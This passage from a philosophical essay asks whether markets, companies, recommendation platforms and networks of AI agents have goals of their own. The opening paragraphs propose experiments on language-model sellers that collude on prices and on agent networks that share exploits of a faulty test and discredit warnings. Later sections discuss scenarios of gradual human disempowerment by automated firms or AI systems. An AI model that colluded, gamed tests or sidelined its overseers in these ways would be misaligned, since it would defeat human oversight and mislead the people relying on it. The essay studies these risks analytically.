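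A similar test for language models would start from the markets where prices stopped changing at 3.00. The experimenters could change demand to move the monopoly price and see whether the sellers followed. They would need mixed groups of models, and a comparison with sellers that ignored their effect on one another. If the sellers tracked the new monopoly price even when each could earn more by undercutting, joint profit would predict their behaviour better than opening prices and inertia.

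In the guessing game, someone could secretly subtract one agent's guess from the total instead of adding it. If the group soon began to hit its targets again, it would pass the adaptation test, but its goal would still be one the agents were given. Finding a goal that only the group has would require a game in which no agent's instructions mention the outcome the group reaches.

The conclusion about the cheating networks would change if the cheating continued despite attempts to stop it. Experimenters could repair the faulty test and leave a different flaw elsewhere. If agents in a network then found and shared the new exploit much faster than the same number of agents working alone, the group would show plasticity. The evidence would be stronger still if agents whose own work had already passed spent effort helping others cheat or discrediting the warnings, because that would serve the group's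 cheating without benefiting those agents.

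## Goals in markets, companies and platforms

A company usually has a charter that states its aims and a board that decides how to pursue them, so it seems easier to attribute a goal to a company than to a biosphere or a pair of pricing programs. A market has no charter or board. A recommendation platform, such as a video site that suggests what to watch next, falls in between, because engineers give its software an objective but nobody designs the behaviour of the people who use it. All three include people with goals of their own, and those goals may explain everything the whole system does.

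### How a board can decide against most of its members

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents over and above their members. They apply a standard much like Dennett's, under which a group is an agent if treating it as one better explains and predicts its behaviour. They accept that a group acts only through its members, but deny that a simple count of the members' views gives the group's views.

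Suppose three directors must decide whether to launch a product. They agree that the company should launch it if it is safe and will make a profit, and otherwise should not.

| Director | Is it safe? | Will it make a profit? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director is consistent, the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. If the directors vote only on the launch, the company drops the product and cannot give a reason, because most directors think it is safe and most think it is profitable. If they vote on the two premises and let the conclusion follow, the company launches a product that two of its three directors would have dropped.

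Now suppose that Ben and Cara answer no to both premises. The votes on the launch would still be one for and two against, but under the second procedure the company would now drop the product. The company can therefore reach opposite decisions even when its members' opinions about the launch are the same. In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit conclude more generally that a rational group's judgment on a proposition cannot generally be a function of its members' judgments on that proposition alone. It also has to depend on their judgments on connected questions.

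Individualists object that talk of a company's beliefs hides what its members are doing. Suppose the directors hold the first set of opinions, and Ben knows the board will vote on the premises. He thinks the product is safe but will lose money, so he stops the launch by voting that it is unsafe. With Cara's vote, that makes a majority. The minutes now record that the company considers the product unsafe, although only one director believes it. Someone who treated the company as an agent would look for the evidence that had convinced it and find none, because the result came from Ben's strategic vote.

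Supporters of group agency can reply that the minutes continue to have effects after the meeting. Staff who have never met Ben will stop work on the product, and the company's lawyers must deal with a written finding that it is dangerous. If all three directors resign, their successors inherit the finding and the voting procedure. Knowing what the company has decided helps predict these effects, while knowing Ben's private opinion is of little use.

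The objection shows that a description of the group cannot replace a description of its members, but the group description can still be useful. It is most useful when a company's procedures constrain its members and outlast them, and least useful when one member can exploit those procedures. Similarly, the simulated countries that voted on pollution resembled single agents only under some voting rules. Many companies do well on all four tests. They correct missed sales targets, keep practices that earned money before, and change their prices when customers respond differently.

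### Why rational buyers need not add up to one rational buyer

The case for treating a market as an agent usually starts from its results. Economists call an outcome *efficient* if nobody could gain from a change without somebody else losing. Under ideal conditions, competition leads to efficient outcomes, so the market can look as if it were pursuing the general good.

Efficiency is too weak a standard to be the goal of an agent that cared about the general good. If two people have ten loaves to divide, every division that hands out all the loaves is efficient, including one that gives all ten to the same person. Such an agent would have to prefer some of these divisions to others, and efficiency does not rank them.

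A market's choices may also be inconsistent, even if every buyer in it is rational. For example, suppose two buyers have £12 each. The first always buys six coffees if he can afford them and spends the rest on tea. The second always buys six teas and spends the rest on coffee.

| Prices | First buyer | Second buyer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee £2, tea £1 | 6 coffees | 6 teas, 3 coffees | 9 coffees, 6 teas |
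| Coffee £1, tea £2 | 6 coffees, 3 teas | 6 teas | 6 coffees, 9 teas |

At the first prices, the two buyers together spend £24 on 9 coffees and 6 teas. They could have had 6 coffees and 9 teas for £21, so a single buyer who did this would seem to prefer the first basket. At the second prices, they spend £24 on 6 coffees and 9 teas, although the first basket would now cost only £21. No single buyer with steady preferences would choose each basket when the other was cheaper. Both people have simple, stable tastes, but the pair as a whole does not.

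In the 1970s the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved a much more general result. *Material needs and aggregate demand* summarises it as showing that total demand "can take on almost any form", however well-behaved each individual's demand is. Economists often deal with this by assuming a *representative agent*, one imaginary buyer whose choices stand for everybody's, but *Material needs and aggregate demand* objects that doing so only sidesteps the problem. Alan Kirman wrote in 1992 that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial", and recommended that economists study how different individuals affect one another.

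The theorem shows that a market of rational buyers need not behave like one rational buyer, so anyone who attributes preferences to a market needs evidence about that market. Some markets may still behave this way, and Kirman himself thought that differences between people might help to save the standard model.

Markets pass the feedback test. A shortage of coffee raises its price, which leads farmers to grow more and drinkers to buy less until the shortage ends. This restores a match between what people offer for sale and what others will pay for. That match can exist at a price many people cannot afford, so restoring it is not the same as serving the people in the market.

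### What competition between firms adds

Firms have many rivals, unlike the biosphere, which fails the selection test because it has none. Firms differ in how they do things, some go out of business, and managers copy the practices of the survivors. If a way of scheduling deliveries spread because it raised profits, raising profits is its function on the selected-effects account. But this copying is much less exact than genetic inheritance, and managers may copy a habit of a firm that was merely lucky.

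These functions belong to the practices, or perhaps to the firms. Competition also changes a market as a whole, for example by leaving three large sellers instead of thirty small ones. But that change can be a side effect of contests between firms, just as the extinction of red squirrels would be a side effect of contests between squirrels. The market itself would have a function only if selection acted on a population of markets.

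States are a better candidate, because there are many of them and they compete. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) discuss the argument by MacInnes and colleagues (2024) that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". If that is right, some institutions may have the function of making their state stronger than its neighbours.

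Selection among firms favours whatever keeps a firm in business, not what customers want as such. A better product may keep a firm in business, but so may a more lenient law. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence governments and public attitudes.

### A platform with an objective and an outcome nobody chose

Suppose the engineers of a video platform train a program to recommend whatever people will watch for longest. Producers can see which videos do well and make more like them. At first, angry videos are 1 per cent of the total, but people watch them slightly longer than calm ones, so each week the ratio of angry videos to calm ones grows by a tenth. After 50 weeks the ratio has grown by a factor of

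$$1.1^{50} \approx 117$$

and angry videos make up about 54 per cent of the total. Suppose also that viewers become more hostile to people who disagree with them. Nobody asked for this. The program contains no measure of anger, the producers wanted an audience, and the viewers wanted something to watch.

The table applies the four tests to two possible goals of this imaginary platform.

| Test | Longer viewing | A more divided public |
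|---|---|---|
| Feedback | If the company bans one gripping format, producers find another and viewing time recovers | If viewers became friendlier but watched as much, nothing would push them apart again |
| Selection | Engineers chose it, and formats spread because they achieved it | A by-product, since formats did not spread because they divided people |
| Prediction | Explains why cliffhangers and cookery videos also do well | Explains only the angry videos |
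| Adaptation | If anger began to drive viewers away, retraining would push angry videos down the ranking | If angry videos stopped dividing people but still held their attention, the ranking would not change |

Longer viewing meets all the criteria for a goal, and a divided public meets none of them. Both may increase together for years, so someone who watched only the two trends could not tell which was the goal.

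The second column would change if training rewarded viewing over a longer period. A program rewarded only for the next video has no incentive to change its viewers, but one rewarded for a whole year of viewing may learn to make people angrier now because angry people will watch more later. Dividing the public could then be a means to the goal, and the program would look for new ways to do it if the old ones stopped working. Engineers could check by training a copy on simulated viewers whose tastes never change. If the copy recommended the same videos, the original was probably not trying to alter anyone's tastes.

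The goal of longer viewing belongs to the program and the company that retrains it. Producers and viewers adapt to the program for their own reasons, and nothing in the table supports attributing a further goal to the platform, its producers and its viewers as a group.

Real platforms may not closely resemble this one. *Memetic Capture* (2026) states that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised political discourse, shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but the 2014 essay it cites on the relevance of algorithms is weak evidence for such large effects. Kulveit and colleagues claim more modestly that human creators cater to the "tastes" and quirks of recommendation algorithms. This behaviour is enough to produce outcomes nobody chose, but the claim doesn't establish what those outcomes are.

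### Whether the purpose of a system is what it does

Many people would reject the distinction between a platform's goal and its side effects. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who applied cybernetics to organisations, held that "the purpose of a system is what it does". He saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. In *What is cybernetics?*, an address to the University of Valladolid, Beer (2002) recommended the maxim as a better starting point than assumptions about anyone's good intentions.

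The maxim is good advice for anyone investigating an organisation, because official aims can be out of date or dishonest. As a definition of purpose, though, it treats failures and side effects as aims, with absurd results, as the blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2025. The purpose of a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients would be to cure two-thirds of them, when in fact it is trying to cure them all and cancer is hard to cure. The purpose of New York's buses would include emitting carbon dioxide.

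In a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025), whose title uses the maxim's initials, Alexander argued that a system's goal can be used to predict what it will do even if it never reaches that goal. Iran's intelligence service has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme, but someone who assumes that it is trying to will correctly expect it to question security staff and intercept messages. Without that assumption, there is no reason to expect espionage rather than an unrelated activity such as gardening.

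Alexander also complained that people use the maxim to pick whichever effect they like least and call it the purpose. One commenter inferred from rising house prices that the government wanted to enrich homeowners. Alexander listed six causes of high prices in his own country, including residents who want quiet suburbs, environmentalists who want to protect open land, and foreign investors who want somewhere to keep their money. Several of these groups would welcome cheaper houses. Prices are high because of the groups' combined efforts, not because of any single purpose.

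Aashish Reddy's reply, *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes...*, defends a narrower version of the maxim. Reddy agrees that the maxim misleads when a system fails because of a hard problem or a strong enemy. But if an organisation could get a different result by changing its own rules and does not, he thinks the result is good evidence of its purpose. His example is a civil service that claims to promote rapid innovation but rewards caution. He also distinguishes goals from purposes, which Alexander treats as synonyms. In Reddy's view, individuals have goals, which depend on their mental states, while systems have purposes, such as a thermostat's purpose of keeping a room warm.

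Reddy's version is much better than the slogan, but an organisation may keep a bad rule without wanting its results. Its members may disagree about what to replace it with, or each of them may be able to block a change that nobody can make alone. Asking what would happen if the effect went away is more reliable. If cleaner engines cut the buses' emissions, nobody would burn extra fuel to restore them, but if a bus broke down, the company would send another. If officials in Reddy's civil service kept finding ways to slow down a fast new procedure, that would be evidence that the system was directed at caution.

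Beer himself did not always explain failure by a hidden purpose. Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, relied on a law that he took from Ashby, the builder of the homeostat. Suppose a regulator faces $V_D$ kinds of disturbance and has $V_R$ possible responses, and that under any one response different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The number of different outcomes, $V_E$, then cannot be smaller than

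$$V_E \geq \frac{V_D}{V_R}$$

A police force with three kinds of response to twelve kinds of crime will get at least four outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the force must sometimes fail, however sincerely its officers try. Beer wrote that police procedures lack the variety to suppress crime, as monetary controls do to regulate an economy. On this explanation, the police are trying to suppress crime but lack the means, which is close to what Alexander would say.

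A commenter quoted the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who held that we should deduce a system's purpose from its behaviour. The commenter added that some systems adapt when people push against them and carry on towards the same result. Alexander conceded that this makes sense for "an un-designed system with no humans in it". An economy is largely undesigned but full of humans, so it falls between the cases on which the two sides agree.

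### Processes that do not depend on who carries them out

Two AI safety arguments about systems of this intermediate kind describe humanity losing control of its future without any person or AI system intending it.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) begins with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and the group still arrives. Critch calls a process *robust* if it continues after such disturbances and *agent-agnostic* if it matters little who performs which step. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explained that the roles in such a process, such as producer and consumer, account for how it unfolds better than the particular agents do.

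Critch's main example is a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that can do a manager's job, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, faster than banks or regulators can follow. Eventually they no longer need people as workers or customers, and they use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need to survive. Other versions of the story end the same way. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries with strict rules either relax them or fall behind.

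Critch attributes this to competitive pressure, which he describes as a control loop that keeps the world moving towards faster production. In the feedback test's terms, the process shows recovery, because other companies replace any company that holds back, and plasticity, because automation can proceed in any order. But Critch declines to call the process an agent, because he thinks that would confuse more than it explained.

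He is right not to, and the restaurant example can mislead here. The walkers all intend to reach the restaurant, so the group persists because every member has that goal. No company in the production web aims to do without humanity. If human workers became cheaper and faster than software, the same competitive pressure would lead companies to hire them. The process is directed at cheaper and faster production, if at anything, and the exclusion of people is a by-product.

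Critch's argument therefore depends only on a stable tendency, but the difference between a tendency and a goal affects which remedies might work. If the process had the goal of excluding people, a tax that made automation unprofitable would only lead it to look for another way to exclude them. If exclusion is a by-product of seeking profit, the tax should reduce it. Companies might still lobby against the tax or move abroad, but they would do so to avoid the cost rather than to exclude people.

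Critch's stories illustrate the kind of process he has in mind, but they don't show how likely it is. A critic can ask why an automated company that still obeys its shareholders would destroy the water they drink. Critch would have to answer that each company does only a small share of the damage and gains a lot by competing, so companies that serve their own shareholders well could together leave all shareholders worse off. People can investigate this claim about competition without settling whether the economy has a goal.

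### Systems that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons why present institutions serve people. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The second, which Kulveit and colleagues think matters even more, is that institutions need people to function. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things that people want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which limited the damage they could do.

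If AI systems can do all this work, people are no longer needed and lose much of their influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and can give less attention to citizens whose taxes they do not need. They argue that institutions may also fail to keep one another in check. If governments distributed the wealth that AI created to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

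Like Critch, they do not think this requires a plot. They write that it could occur without "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", as people and institutions follow local incentives. They describe state services as a by-product of states' dependence on their citizens. Their argument is about the loss of a feedback, much as Daisyworld heats up when its white daisies can no longer cool it, without anything aiming at the heat.

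Some of their more extreme scenarios do attribute goals to states, which might come to optimise for their own persistence and power and see people as threats to manage. This is a stronger claim, because such a state would actively defeat attempts to restore human influence, while a state that had merely stopped needing its citizens might not. The main argument does not depend on this claim, and evidence for the main argument, such as a fall in workers' share of income, would not support it.

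The same outcome could also result from a goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that, even without competition, it could be rational for a single AI system whose objective included human welfare to leave people with formal authority but no real influence. Finding that people could still vote but had lost their power would not show whether competition or an AI system's goal was the cause.

Critics of the argument mostly doubt that the tendency is stable. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only reinforcing feedbacks. People who lose their jobs or influence, or merely expect to, may organise, strike or vote for restrictions. He finds it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without serious conflict. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated the question of why people would not notice and stop the process, and answered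 that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Reinforcing and opposing feedbacks surely both exist, and the argument depends on which are stronger, but neither side estimates their strength.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises two further doubts. Its rough guess is that such outcomes are a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. It also argues that handing decisions to AI systems could be good for people if the systems were aligned with them. Other critics expect that people with trustworthy AI advisers would ask them where events were heading and act on the answer. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors replied that even perfectly loyal advisers might fail to solve problems that require many parties to act together. If every state in an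 arms race had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might agree to end the race or invent more dangerous ways to threaten one another. He was not certain, and thought the answer depended on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent.

### Whether blaming the system excuses the people in it

If competition drives a harmful process, each participant has an excuse. A manager can say the market forced the decision and that someone else would have done the same. Critch's account could seem to support this excuse, since it treats the agents as interchangeable.

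Critch himself does not draw that conclusion. He regards explanations in terms of agents and of competitive pressure as compatible, like a chemist's and a biologist's descriptions of the same body. The first suggests making sure that each agent strongly objects to harming people, and the second suggests reducing the pressure. He considers both valuable and arguably necessary.

The manager's excuse is also weaker than it looks. If any replacement would have made the same decision, refusing alone would have changed little, but companies can still support a rule that binds all of them. Some resist such rules instead, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies building AI systems already have an incentive to oppose regulation for the sake of future profits. A company that lobbies against a common rule helps maintain the pressure it later cites as an excuse. Jedlička makes a related point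 using the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

Who should answer for an outcome depends partly on whether there is a group agent to hold responsible. If the directors launch the product and it injures someone, a court can make the company pay, even though two of the three directors opposed the launch. The directors can still be held responsible too, because they chose the voting procedure and could have changed it. A market has no funds or procedures of its own, so blaming "the market" holds nobody responsible unless it leads to the people who set its rules or kept others from changing them.

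Applying Beer's maxim carries the opposite risk, that of accusing people of aiming at everything their institutions do. The video platform shows why neither extreme is right. Its engineers did not aim to divide the public, and at first may have had no reason to expect that they would. If their own data later reveals the effect and the company keeps the same objective, the division is still a side effect, but the people who chose to keep the objective have knowingly accepted it. They can be to blame for accepting it even if no person or system had division as a goal.
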